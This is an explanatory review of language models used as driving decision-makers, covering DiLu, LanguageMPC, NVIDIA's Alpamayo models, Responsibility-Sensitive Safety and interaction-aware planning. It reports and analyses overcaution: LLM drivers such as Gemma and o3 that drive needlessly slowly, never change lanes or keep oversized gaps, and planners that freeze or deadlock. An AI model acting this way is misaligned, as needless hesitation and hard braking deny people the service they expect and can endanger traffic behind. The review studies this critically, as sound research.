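# Can Language Models Drive Safely and Efficiently? Decision-Making and Safety Assurance in Autonomous Driving

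## What does it mean for a language model to drive a car?

In an automated vehicle, software does the steering, braking and accelerating. Since 2023, several research groups and companies have built that software around large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models learn from huge amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. In some driving systems, the model receives a written description of the traffic and outputs a driving action. In others, it receives camera images and outputs a path for the car to follow, with a sentence or two of explanation. Most of the evidence on how well these systems drive comes from simulators.

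Driving involves decisions on four timescales. The route is the choice of roads, and may hold for an hour. A manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or staying behind a slower vehicle, takes several seconds. The trajectory is the planned path over the next few seconds, with a time for each position, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) lists the modules that conventional software uses: perception (what is around the car), prediction (what nearby road users will do next), planning and control. A language model can assist any of them, but it is usually used to choose the manoeuvre, a decision that people can easily put into words. Newer models also produce the trajectory.

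Engineers design an automated driving system to work only within an operational design domain (ODD), a specified range of roads, weather, speeds and traffic, such as dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 km/h. Good results in one domain are a poor guide to results in another. Any safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a given use, has to name the domain it covers.

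### Why developers wanted language

Software that imitates recorded human driving can handle ordinary traffic, because recordings of it are plentiful, but it struggles with rare situations. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a truck ahead that is about to lose its cargo. A person who has never seen this keeps a distance anyway, from common sense, whereas a network that learns from recordings first needs many similar ones. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about trucks, cargo and falling objects, so researchers hoped they would apply the same common sense to driving. NVIDIA, a chip maker that publishes open driving models of this kind, still gives rare and hard-to-anticipate situations as its reason for building them.

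With a language model, a passenger could also ask the car for a gentler ride, and an engineer or a regulator could read why it braked. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on NVIDIA's first model of this type, adds that software could check the written reasoning while the car drives, and that developers could score it and train the model on the score. In NVIDIA's tests, the model with written reasoning planned up to 12 percent more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories, which is a modest gain.

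### A lorry, a gap and a car coming up behind

In an everyday motorway scene, the ego vehicle (engineers' term for the vehicle whose decisions are being discussed) is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the right-hand lane. A lorry 40 m ahead is travelling at 20 m/s, and a car 30 m behind in the left lane is travelling at 31 m/s. The ego vehicle can slow down and wait, or pull out in front of the car.

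A common measure of urgency is time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two vehicles would meet if both kept their present speed. It is the gap divided by the closing speed. For the lorry, that gives 40 / (25 − 20) = 8 seconds. If the ego vehicle moved left without accelerating, the car behind would reach it in 30 / (31 − 25) = 5 seconds. The measure is crude because drivers change speed. The car behind may brake to let the ego vehicle in, or speed up to shut it out. TTC also indicates no danger when the vehicle in front is faster, however small the gap, because the gap is not closing.

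### A text agent that picks an action

DiLu, from 2023, is an early text agent, a language model that receives the traffic scene as text and answers with a driving action. A conventional program first describes the scene in sentences, giving the position, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. These numbers come directly from the simulator, so the model doesn't have to detect other vehicles itself. DiLu then converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar scenes close together, and searches its memory for the nearest earlier scenes. Each is stored with the reasoning that led to a good decision. The program puts a few of these examples into the prompt with the new scene. The language model, GPT-3.5, writes its stated reasoning, or chain of thought, and ends with the number of one of five high-level actions: accelerate, keep speed, slow down,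 change lane left or change lane right. A conventional controller carries out the action, and the cycle repeats a second later.

For the lorry scene, sound reasoning would compare the 8 seconds with the 5, then choose to slow down or change lane. Traces printed by Wen and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In one, the model wrote that a gap of 29.55 m was larger than its preferred 30 m. In two traces where it approved a lane change, it checked the car ahead in the target lane but never mentioned the road behind, where the danger lies in the lorry scene.

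DiLu can also learn from crashes. After a collision, a reflection step passes the faulty reasoning to a stronger model, GPT-4, which looks for the error and writes a corrected version for the memory. In the paper's example, the ego vehicle had changed lanes into a car 0.34 m ahead of it and 1.52 m/s slower. GPT-4 added the missing time-to-collision calculation, 0.34 / 1.52 = 0.22 seconds, and chose to slow down instead. The decision is right, but the calculation ignores the length of the cars. Cars are several metres long, so with positions 0.34 m apart the two were already side by side.

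DiLu drove much better with its memory. The median run lasted less than 5 seconds before a collision without stored examples and at least 25 seconds with 40 of them; a run counted as a success at 30 seconds. On a simulated four-lane motorway, DiLu completed 70 percent of its runs without a collision and crashed in the rest. With only 40 examples, it performed about as well as GRAD, which had learned by trial and error over 600,000 training episodes and succeeded in 69 percent of runs. When Wen and colleagues moved DiLu to a five-lane road with denser traffic, its success rate halved to 35 percent, which illustrates why the design domain matters.

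### A language model that adjusts a conventional planner

*LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model less direct control of the vehicle. The system uses model predictive control (MPC), a standard engineering method. At each step, a program computes the sequence of accelerations and steering angles with the lowest cost over a short horizon, carries out the first action, and repeats the calculation. The cost has three parts. The first grows as the vehicle strays from a reference path, and the second penalises rough or unwanted actions. The third concerns safety and sums (d − D)² over the nearby vehicles, where d is the actual distance and D the desired one. As printed, the formula penalises gaps that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow.

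Every few seconds the language model, again GPT-3.5, configures this calculation. It picks one of three reference paths, which follow the centres of the nearest lanes. It marks which vehicles need attention, and the program sets the data for all the others to zero. Because language models handle exact numbers badly, it suggests an action as a range of values, and the program takes the midpoint. Finally, it selects the weights of the cost terms from a prepared set.

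Sha and colleagues tested a scene similar to the lorry one. The ego vehicle slowed down and followed the slower car ahead when instructed to drive conservatively, and overtook it when instructed to drive aggressively. The design is attractive because the planner contains a model of how the vehicle moves and keeps running while the language model is still generating its output.

Its weak point is that it relies on the language model to mark which vehicles matter. If the model dismisses the car in the left lane as irrelevant, that car drops out of the safety term, and the planner will compute a smooth path straight in front of it. The safety term is also a penalty rather than a hard limit, so a heavy enough weight on another term can override it. Sha and colleagues write that their system had no collisions, but their results list three in the 25 scenes with a sudden obstacle, compared with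 eight for the planner alone. In a related design, Wang and colleagues let GPT-4 choose only the target lane and made the safety distance a hard limit. If GPT-4 makes an unsafe choice, the planner finds no solution and the decision goes back to GPT-4.

### One model from camera to trajectory

Newer designs have replaced these systems from 2023 and 2024. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, gives the main reason, which is that words capture geometry and motion only indirectly. "Rubbish bin" and "stalled car" have very different meanings, but a driver has to avoid both objects in the same way. Many later systems therefore use a more physical representation between perception and action, such as a predicted image of the road, a marked region of the camera image, or internal states that no person can read. Written reasoning is still the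 most common approach in the survey. It is now often part of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single model that takes camera images and text and produces both language and a driving path.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is the leading open example. The first model, published in 2025 as Alpamayo-R1 and later renamed Alpamayo 1, has about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has about 34 billion. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes these large models as teachers that run in data centres and help train smaller ones for the car. In November 2026, NVIDIA followed with Alpamayo 2 Edge, which is meant to run in the car itself. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), its reasoning part has 2 billion parameters and writes an explanation only when the situation requires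 one.

An Alpamayo model has two main parts, a reasoning backbone and an action expert. The backbone is a language model that also accepts images. It takes in frames from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes what NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, a short text that ties a driving decision to the facts behind it. The action expert is a diffusion network that turns random noise into a trajectory in small steps, much as many image generators produce a picture. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the action expert can draw on the backbone's stored values for the images, the prompt and the Chain of Causation. The text is therefore available to the network that produces the trajectory, but only experiments can show how much it changes the trajectory.

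In training, the action expert receives a blend of noise and a recorded drive, (1 − t) × noise + t × drive, with t between 0 and 1. It learns to output drive − noise, the direction from the noise to the drive. In use, it starts with pure noise and takes ten steps. At each step it computes a direction and adds a tenth of the result to what it has. This produces 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second over 6.4 seconds. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends).

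Simple equations of motion then convert the pairs into positions. For example, speed changes at each step by 0.1 × acceleration. In the lorry scene, 50 steps at −1 m/s² would slow the ego vehicle from 25 m/s to the lorry's 20 m/s, leaving 27.5 m between them. NVIDIA chose this form because sensor noise interfered when the model learned positions directly, and because it produces paths that a car can follow. The equations don't account for other vehicles, so a path that the car can follow may still lead to a collision with the lorry.

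To create separate training data for the explanations, human annotators and other AI models labelled video clips at the moment of decision, typically half a second before the driver acted. They chose from a fixed list of driving decisions and could cite only causes visible up to that moment, so that the explanations would not rely on hindsight. The list includes decisions that fit the lorry scene well, such as following the vehicle ahead, adjusting speed to find a gap for a lane change, accelerating to overtake, and abandoning a lane change halfway. The model then undergoes reinforcement learning, in which it practises and receives higher scores for explanations that agree with the trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture as the first model but received additional reinforcement learning, which *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes as a way to make the model's reasoning and actions consistent.

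Responding to a car coming up from behind depends as much on the choice of cameras as on the reasoning. Alpamayo 1 uses four cameras by default, none of which faces backwards, so the car may not appear in its input. Alpamayo 2 Super, the larger model, accepts up to seven, which together cover 360 degrees, and NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* lists safer lane changes among the benefits. The model can also output a high-level action, such as yielding or changing lanes, along with the trajectory.

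Language models keep their familiar faults when they drive. They can describe objects that are not there, and Wen and colleagues concede that DiLu does not fully prevent this. Text agents can also overlook how a vehicle moves. When Wang and colleagues tested an earlier agent, it crashed in four of five simulated runs, which they attributed to a basic controller and a safety rule that ignored vehicle dynamics. The same scene can produce different answers because these models sample their words partly at random, and Alpamayo also samples its paths this way. Generating text also takes time, from 5 to 10 seconds per decision in DiLu down to less than a fifth of a second in Alpamayo 2 Edge.

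### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a planned trajectory with a recorded one, and the plan has no effect on the scene. Suppose the human driver in the recording waited behind a lorry. A model that pulls out into the left lane scores badly, however safe the gap was, because its path is a lane away from the recorded one. The car already in that lane continues as it did in the recording, even though the ego vehicle has moved in front of it. NVIDIA uses a lane change to explain the same limitation.

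In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's decisions change what happens next. The simulator carries out the start of the model's plan, moves the traffic, produces new camera images and runs the model again, so small errors can build up into large ones. Other drivers respond to the vehicle only if the simulator includes a model of their behaviour.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give quite different results. For open-loop tests, NVIDIA has the model propose six trajectories and reports how far the closest one lies, on average, from the recorded path. On difficult scenes, this distance is 0.916 m for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.911 m for Alpamayo 2 Super, which is half a centimetre better but more than three times the size. In closed-loop simulation, the score rises more noticeably, from 1.37 to 1.50, although the margins of 0.10 and 0.13 overlap. The open-loop figure is also flattering, since a car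 can drive only one trajectory and the figure counts the best of six.

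## Why do safety and progress conflict in traffic?

A car in traffic has to leave room for what other drivers might do, which takes time and road space. This trade-off is the same whether a person, a conventional program or a language model makes the decisions. It exists even in the simplest case, when one car follows another in a single lane.

### The price of a safe gap

Suppose the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The ego vehicle carries on at full speed for its reaction time, then brakes too. The smallest starting distance that avoids a crash is

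d = v²/(2b) − u²/(2c) + v·t

Here v and b are the speed and braking deceleration of the ego vehicle, u and c are those of the car ahead, and t is the reaction time. The term v²/(2b) is the ego vehicle's braking distance, u²/(2c) is how far the car ahead travels before it stops, and v·t is how far the ego vehicle travels before its brakes come on. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses this formula to turn the German rule on following distance into a rule a computer can check. Its tests set b to 6 m/s² and t to 0.4 seconds.

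With both cars at 25 m/s and c at 8 m/s², the distance is 52.1 − 39.1 + 10, or about 23 m. If engineers worry that some cars brake harder and raise c to 10 m/s², the distance becomes 52.1 − 31.3 + 10, or about 31 m. The more pessimistic assumption about the other car's braking adds 8 m to the distance, even though the traffic is the same.

If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly this distance, a lane carries about 3,200 cars an hour with the 23 m gap and 2,500 with the 31 m gap. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider the extreme case where c is infinite. The ego vehicle then has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic can no longer flow normally. In the example, the gap would grow to 62 m and the lane would carry about 1,340 cars an hour.

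A long gap also encourages other drivers to pull in. If a car pulls into the middle of the 31 m gap, it leaves 13 m in front of the ego vehicle, which then has to drop back by 18 m. Until it does, it is closer to the car ahead than even the optimistic assumption allows. Restoring the gap makes room for another car to pull in.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No car can make itself absolutely safe. On a busy motorway, a car with neighbours on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep it in the car park. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore set a different goal. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), describes a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It has five rules:

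- Do not hit the car ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, and never take it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

The following rule uses the distance formula with one addition. The ego vehicle might be accelerating at the moment the car ahead brakes, so the formula becomes

d = v·t + ½a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

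where a is the highest acceleration during the reaction time. With a at 2 m/s², the 23 m in the example become 26.6 m. Whenever the gap falls below d, the car must respond. It has t seconds to react, and then has to brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

The proof starts from the fact that two cars can't collide without first coming closer than d. This distance is defined to be just long enough for the response, so the rear car either regains a safe gap or stops without contact. The same argument then applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for motion along the lane using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. The guarantee holds only while the car ahead brakes no harder than c. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values determine both how often the proof applies and how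 defensively the car drives.

RSS leaves room for progress. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the model in a logic of duties and permissions, interprets it as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly reject a stricter rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because a car following that rule would block traffic.

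Even so, RSS is demanding. In the lorry scene, the ego vehicle is 40 m behind a slower lorry, and the time to collision is a comfortable 8 seconds. But the basic formula, with c at 8, requires a gap of 37 m. The ego vehicle closes the spare 3 m in 0.6 seconds, so it has to act almost at once. The same formula requires 53 m between the ego vehicle and the car approaching at 31 m/s in the left lane. That gap is only 30 m, so the ego vehicle can't pull out and has to slow down.

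### The freezing robot problem

In dense traffic, a gap that satisfies the formula may never appear. If every car in a lane drives at 25 m/s and keeps a 23 m gap, a car that wants to join needs 23 m ahead of it, 5 m for itself and 23 m behind, or 51 m in total. People can join such lanes because other drivers let them in.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the same difficulty for a robot moving through a crowd. The robot's planner predicted where each person would go and then looked for a free path. Above a certain crowd density, it classified every path as unsafe, and the robot stopped or made needless detours. Researchers usually attributed this to uncertainty. The further ahead the planner predicts, the larger the area where each person might be, until these areas cover the whole floor. Many researchers therefore tried to make the predictions more precise.

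Trautman and Krause argued that sharper predictions would not solve the problem, and Trautman (2013) explains why in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Even if the robot knows the exact future path of every person, the combined length and collision penalties of its own best path depend on the space those paths leave free. As more people enter a fixed area, that space shrinks and the lowest possible total rises without limit. Uncertainty enlarges the occupied area, so it can only increase the total. The mistake is to treat people's paths as fixed, when people would step aside for the robot. Such a robot will take a detour around even two people walking shoulder to shoulder, although they would have parted to let it through.

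Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. The program starts with a separate prediction for each of them. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment, 1 − α·exp(−s²/(2h²)), where s is the distance between the two, h sets how far the effect reaches, and α lies between 0.9 and 0.99. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and at most 0.1 when they are in the same spot. Combinations in which two paths collide therefore become improbable, and those in which both bend a little become likely. The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination.

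Planning for cooperation was also safer. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports 488 runs among real people, in which a planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best one that did. In one cafeteria run, a robot using a planner without cooperation hit the wall while trying to get out of people's way. These numbers don't transfer to cars, which are faster and heavier and have to keep to lanes, but the argument still applies because it depends only on limited space and on others who react.

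### A merge that needs a first move

When an ego vehicle merges from a ramp into a dense lane moving at 10 m/s, the gaps between cars may be only 10 m. At this speed the formula gives a safe distance of 6.1 m (with b at 6, c at 8 and t at 0.4), so the ego vehicle needs 6.1 m ahead, 5 m for its own length and 6.1 m behind, or about 17 m in total. A planner that assumes every car will hold its speed predicts that every gap will stay at 10 m, so it always chooses to wait. Because the ego vehicle waits, other drivers have no reason to make room, and the gaps stay at 10 m.

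The ego vehicle can test whether a driver will make room for it, which engineers call probing. It indicates, draws level with a gap and moves towards the edge of its lane. If the driver behind the gap slows to 8 m/s, the gap grows by 2 m every second and reaches 18 m after four seconds. If that driver holds speed, the ego vehicle can drop back and try the next gap. A failed attempt does little harm as long as the car hasn't crossed the line and still has more than the 12.3 m of ramp it needs to stop.

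In a simulation from *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the ego vehicle accelerates briefly after 0.6 seconds, the other driver yields, and the ego vehicle merges in front. Planners that don't probe the other driver this way merge behind in the same scene.

Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. They gave several planners the same prediction network and method of generating candidate paths, and varied how willing the simulated drivers were to cooperate. A planner that predicted first and planned afterwards managed to enter an occupied neighbouring lane in 37.5 percent of runs, while a probing planner did so in 75 percent and took about a second less. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

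### Planning for the worst case or for the likely response

Worst-case planning allows for everything another road user could do, and the range of possibilities grows quickly with time. A car at 25 m/s that can brake or accelerate at 6 m/s² may be 3 m from its expected position after one second, and 27 m after three. A plan covering several seconds soon runs out of space that no other road user could reach. In practice, engineers therefore plan for less than the full worst case. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains that they leave out behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame, and that the resulting guarantees cover the next one or two seconds. The car may still stand still when it could go, and it may crash if another road user does something the planner ruled out.

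Interaction-aware planning predicts how others will respond to each action the ego vehicle might take, and uses those predictions to choose one. This gets the vehicle through traffic, but it depends on people reacting as predicted. In Mustafa and colleagues' simulated ramp merge, three planners that accounted for reactions but did not probe how drivers would respond crashed in 15 to 25 percent of runs, because they wrongly predicted that approaching drivers would yield. The planner that did probe had no crashes.

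A car can also make progress by being inconsiderate to other drivers. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that cars that plan on influencing people cut them off, or inch forward at junctions to go first. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the merging car accelerates to test how drivers react, then moves in ahead of a more conservative one. This is sensible for one car, but if a whole fleet did it, careful drivers would have to keep giving way so that everyone else could make progress.

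Some designs combine the two approaches. *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (2020) has the ego vehicle plan as if others will be uncooperative for a limited time, which engineers can lengthen to make the vehicle more defensive. The switching controller in the 2025 merge example probes how others respond while backing out is still easy, then switches to worst-case planning close to the merging point. This seems the soundest way to combine them, because the car can try a manoeuvre based on a likely response but should commit only if it could also survive an unlikely one.

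### When hesitation becomes a hazard

Slower driving isn't automatically safer. In the ramp merge, the planner that predicted first and planned afterwards was the slowest of the five, taking 11.5 seconds against 8.3 for the probing planner, and it still crashed in 10 percent of runs. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, it deadlocked in 15 percent of runs and crashed in 5 percent. One of the planners that reacted without probing deadlocked in 30 percent. On a real road, a deadlocked car could block a junction. The probing planner deadlocked in 5 percent of runs and never crashed, but with 20 runs per planner, 5 percent is a single run.

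The risk of a rear-end crash depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose a human driver follows the ego vehicle at 25 m/s, one second (25 m) behind, and needs one second to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² for no good reason and the driver then brakes at 6 m/s², the driver hits it at about 12 m/s. If the ego vehicle had braked at 3 m/s² instead, the gap would have shrunk by only about 3 m. By the formula, the driver was following too closely, as many drivers do, and would usually carry much of the blame, but the crash would not have happened without the needless hard braking. Estimating how often this happens requires road-crash records, since simulated drivers may keep safer distances than real ones.

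German traffic rules require drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the car ahead brakes suddenly, and they forbid the driver ahead from braking abruptly without reason. Driving so slowly that it obstructs traffic is also an offence, unless there is a good reason.

These duties can conflict. Lin and colleagues describe a simulated car approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, too fast for its distance to the car ahead. It could restore a safe distance only by braking abruptly. Their system uses a fail-safe action, a prepared stop, and their version of the braking rule counts any fail-safe action as justified. That is reasonable in an emergency, but a car that triggered its fail-safe far too often would still comply with this rule, even though the drivers behind it would face repeated hard stops.

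### Measuring safety and progress together

Almost any planner can look good when judged by a single metric. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) compared versions of the same planner in 2,880 simulations of merges and junction crossings with one other driver.

| Version of the planner | Succeeded | Crashed | Neither | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans on its best guess about the other driver | 78.4% | 5.6% | 16.0% | 5.01 s |
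| Keeps a fixed margin for the worst outcomes | 86.7% | 0.5% | 12.8% | 7.92 s |
| Probes, without an adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 6.21 s |
| Probes, with a margin that shrinks as it learns | 92.9% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 5.63 s |

The fixed margin had the fewest crashes, while the best guess was the fastest but crashed about eleven times as often. The adaptive version adds a buffer in proportion to its uncertainty about how aggressive the other driver is, so the buffer shrinks as that uncertainty falls. It had four more crashes per thousand runs than the fixed margin, but it finished more than two seconds sooner and failed less often. Whether that makes it better depends on how severe the crashes are, which a crash rate doesn't measure. Each run also had only two vehicles, so the results don't include any delay or danger to traffic behind.

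Crashes are rare and happen too late to explain much, so finer measures help. In *LA-RL*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a language-model driver with separate scores for progress (speed, useful lane changes and overtaking) and safety (collisions, time to collision and distance to other vehicles). They warn that the common practice of rewarding speed and punishing collisions can produce an overly cautious driver. However, overtaking is a doubtful measure of progress because it favours assertive driving even when the car gains no time.

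A fair comparison reports, for the same runs, how often the car completed its task, how long it took, how often it got stuck and how often it crashed. It also reports the closest approaches, the number of hard stops and how much the car delayed other road users. Every system must be tested with the same traffic density, time limit and mix of cooperative and uncooperative drivers. A system has a conservative bias if it systematically prefers to slow or wait where a faster action would also be safe. To establish this bias, testers must also show that a faster action was available in those scenes and would have passed the same safety test.

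## Do language models avoid crashes by driving too slowly?

A car that drives slowly enough will rarely hit anything ahead of it, so a low crash rate can hide a conservative bias. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias in two language models driving in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator. One model crashed less often than a driver trained by trial and error, but it drove close to the lowest available speed. The other was also slow on the motorway and still crashed slightly more often than the trained driver.

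### Two language models and a learned driver

The models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B, have 12 and 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. At each step, the model received four numbers: the speed of the ego vehicle and the time to collision in the left lane, its own lane and the right lane. Like DiLu, it output one of five high-level actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes. The simulator's default is one decision per second, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Highway*.

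The learned driver was a small neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It used the same four numbers and five actions, and was trained for 50,000 steps in a single scenario, highway-fast, which has three lanes and 20 other cars by default. The test also included highway, a busier motorway with four lanes, and merge, a junction with a ramp. Each driver completed 100 runs per scenario, from the same 100 starting scenes.

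Anvar and colleagues report average speed as a score, where 0 means 20 m/s and 1 means 30 m/s. Gemma's score of 0.05 on highway-fast therefore means 20.5 m/s, and the learned driver's 0.64 means 26.4 m/s.

| Scenario | Driver | Runs without a collision | Average speed | Lane changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Learned driver | 89% | 26.8 m/s | 4.47 |
| Highway | Gemma | 91% | 20.7 m/s | 0 |
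| Highway | Qwen | 87% | 22.3 m/s | 0.06 |
| Highway-fast | Learned driver | 79% | 26.4 m/s | 3.61 |
| Highway-fast | Gemma | 94% | 20.5 m/s | 0 |
| Highway-fast | Qwen | 72% | 22.6 m/s | 0.03 |
| Merge | Learned driver | 73% | 27.4 m/s | 1.07 |
| Merge | Gemma | 75% | 21.4 m/s | 0 |
| Merge | Qwen | 31% | 25.6 m/s | 0.01 |

Gemma would need just over eight minutes to drive 10 km at its highway-fast speed, and the learned driver a little over six. None of these drivers is anywhere near safe enough for a road. Even Gemma's best result is six crashes in 100 half-minute runs.

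Anvar and colleagues conclude that small language models have a systematic conservative bias, because both models drove slowly despite an instruction to keep up a high speed when it was safe. The table clearly shows the slow driving, but it is less clear whether the models themselves caused it, since the prompt, the simulator and the choice of input all favored slow driving.

### How much caution the prompt requested

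The researchers told the models to put safety first, to treat any time to collision below 2 seconds as dangerous, and to speed up only if their own lane was clear for more than 3 seconds. They set a target of about 30 m/s "if safe", but allowed the models to slow down when unsure. A model that is often unsure can follow these instructions and still drive slowly, so part of the bias toward slow driving came from the instructions.

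Some of the models' caution went beyond the prompt's instructions. Anvar and colleagues gave both models three test scenes and compared their answers with what a person would probably choose from the same prompt. In one scene, the ego vehicle was driving at 25 m/s with 6 seconds to collision in its own lane. A person would probably have accelerated, but both models held their speed. In another, the time to collision was 1 second in the left lane and the vehicle's own lane, and 4 seconds in the right lane. Both models slowed down, which is defensible with so little time, but the prompt recommended a lane change in exactly this situation. In the third, Gemma accelerated and Qwen held its speed, and the researchers considered both choices reasonable. Three scenes are too few to measure a bias, but Gemma also never changed lanes in 300 runs, which fits the same pattern.

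Removing the cautious instructions is a better way to test whether caution comes from the prompt. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov did this in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), using two larger models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their simulation, two cars approach a point where their lanes join, neither has right of way, and each can only accelerate or brake. Two copies of the same model drove the cars, and the researchers compared the results with 962 runs by pairs of people.

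With the full prompt, o3 never crashed in 110 runs, but it left an average gap of 9.28 m, compared with 3.85 m for people. The gap barely changed when the researchers deleted either the instruction to keep a conservative distance (9.42 m) or the one to avoid collisions (9.06 m). So o3's caution didn't depend on either instruction alone, though the one left in the prompt may have been enough to produce it.

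Given the same prompt, Gemini kept an average gap of 3.84 m, almost the same as the human average, but crashed in 25 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent for people. Language models are therefore not all excessively cautious, and a humanlike average gap is not evidence of safe driving.

### Why the simulator favours slow cars

Anvar and colleagues point out that their simulator may make slow driving look safer than it is, because faster traffic pulls away and leaves the road around a slow driver empty. The simulator's code shows how strong this effect is. The Farama Foundation's code for the motorway scenarios creates the ego vehicle first, at 25 m/s. *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* then places each new car ahead of all the earlier ones, at a starting speed of 70 to 80 percent of the speed limit, which is 21 to 24 m/s with the default limit of 30 m/s.

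At the start of a run, then, all the other cars are ahead of the ego vehicle. The Farama Foundation lists three default target speeds. The slowest is 20 m/s, which is below every other car's starting speed, so an ego vehicle that slows to it falls further behind all the other cars.

The cars in highway-fast start about 24 m apart. As a rough estimate, if they all kept an average starting speed of 22.5 m/s, a driver at 26.4 m/s would gain 117 m on them in 30 seconds and catch up with four or five cars, while a driver at 20.5 m/s would lose 60 m and catch up with none. The faster driver has to deal with much more traffic, so its higher crash rate doesn't show that its decisions are worse. A crash rate per car overtaken, or per kilometre in dense traffic, would be a fairer comparison.

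On a real motorway, a needlessly slow car delays and endangers the traffic behind it. In this simulator, a car has traffic behind it only if it overtakes, so a slow car delays nobody and cannot be hit from behind.

The reward used to train the learned driver also favours caution. The simulator adds points for speed and for keeping right, subtracts points for a crash, and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. With the default weights, a car at 20 m/s that has not crashed still earns at least two thirds of the maximum every second, while a crash ends the run and all further reward. The learned driver accordingly became more careful with practice. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, the share of its highway runs without a collision rose from 63 to 89 percent, and its average speed fell from 28.3 to 26.8 m/s.

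### What the merge result can show

Qwen's 31 percent on merge is the worst figure in the study. It is easy to misread, because the ego vehicle's task in this scenario is to make room for another car to merge. In the Farama Foundation's code, the ego vehicle is already on the motorway at 30 m/s, and the other car is on the ramp at 20 m/s.

The four numbers leave out most of what a driver would need for this, including that there is a ramp, where it ends, and that the car on it will have to move over. The same time to collision can also correspond to very different distances. The 8 seconds in the lorry scene came from a gap of 40 m, but a gap of 8 m that closes at 1 m/s gives the same figure and leaves far less room for another car to pull in. Anvar and colleagues blame the poor results on merge on missing information, such as turn signals and positions within the lanes.

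This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen also used the available information badly. The learned driver had the same four numbers and had never trained on merge, but it still avoided a collision in 73 percent of runs.

Its average speed of 25.6 m/s also probably understates how cautiously it drove. The ego vehicle starts at 30 m/s, a run ends at the first crash, and every run counts equally towards the average. A run that ends in an early crash therefore contributes a speed close to 30 m/s, even if the model was slowing the vehicle down.

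### Language models that only score the training

Anvar and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the language model only scored a learned driver's actions during training. It rated each action from 0 to 10, based on the ego vehicle's speed and the time to collision in its lane before and after the action. The driver learned from a mixture of this score and the simulator's reward. After training, it drove without the language model, which avoids any delay for generating text.

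The results depended heavily on which model gave the scores. Drivers trained with Gemma's scores finished 84 to 100 percent of runs without a collision, at average speeds of 22.0 to 24.8 m/s. Drivers trained with Qwen's scores finished 46 to 96 percent without a collision, at 22.6 to 28.1 m/s. In the study's 18 pairs of hybrids that differ only in the scoring model, the driver trained with Gemma's scores crashed less often in 16 pairs and drove more slowly in 17.

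Several hybrids fall outside the range between the learned driver and the language model, although Anvar and colleagues write that they always fall within it. On merge, one hybrid trained with Gemma's scores avoided a collision in 98 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent for the learned driver and 75 percent for Gemma itself.

They also attribute some differences to the way they mixed the two signals, but their own formulas are evidence against this. Let R be the simulator's reward and s the language model's score, both between 0 and 1. The first scheme uses R + s, and the second uses (R + s)/2. The third takes R + (s − 0.5), which lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which again gives (R + s)/2. The second and third schemes are therefore identical, and the first is twice as large, which doesn't change which way of driving earns the most.

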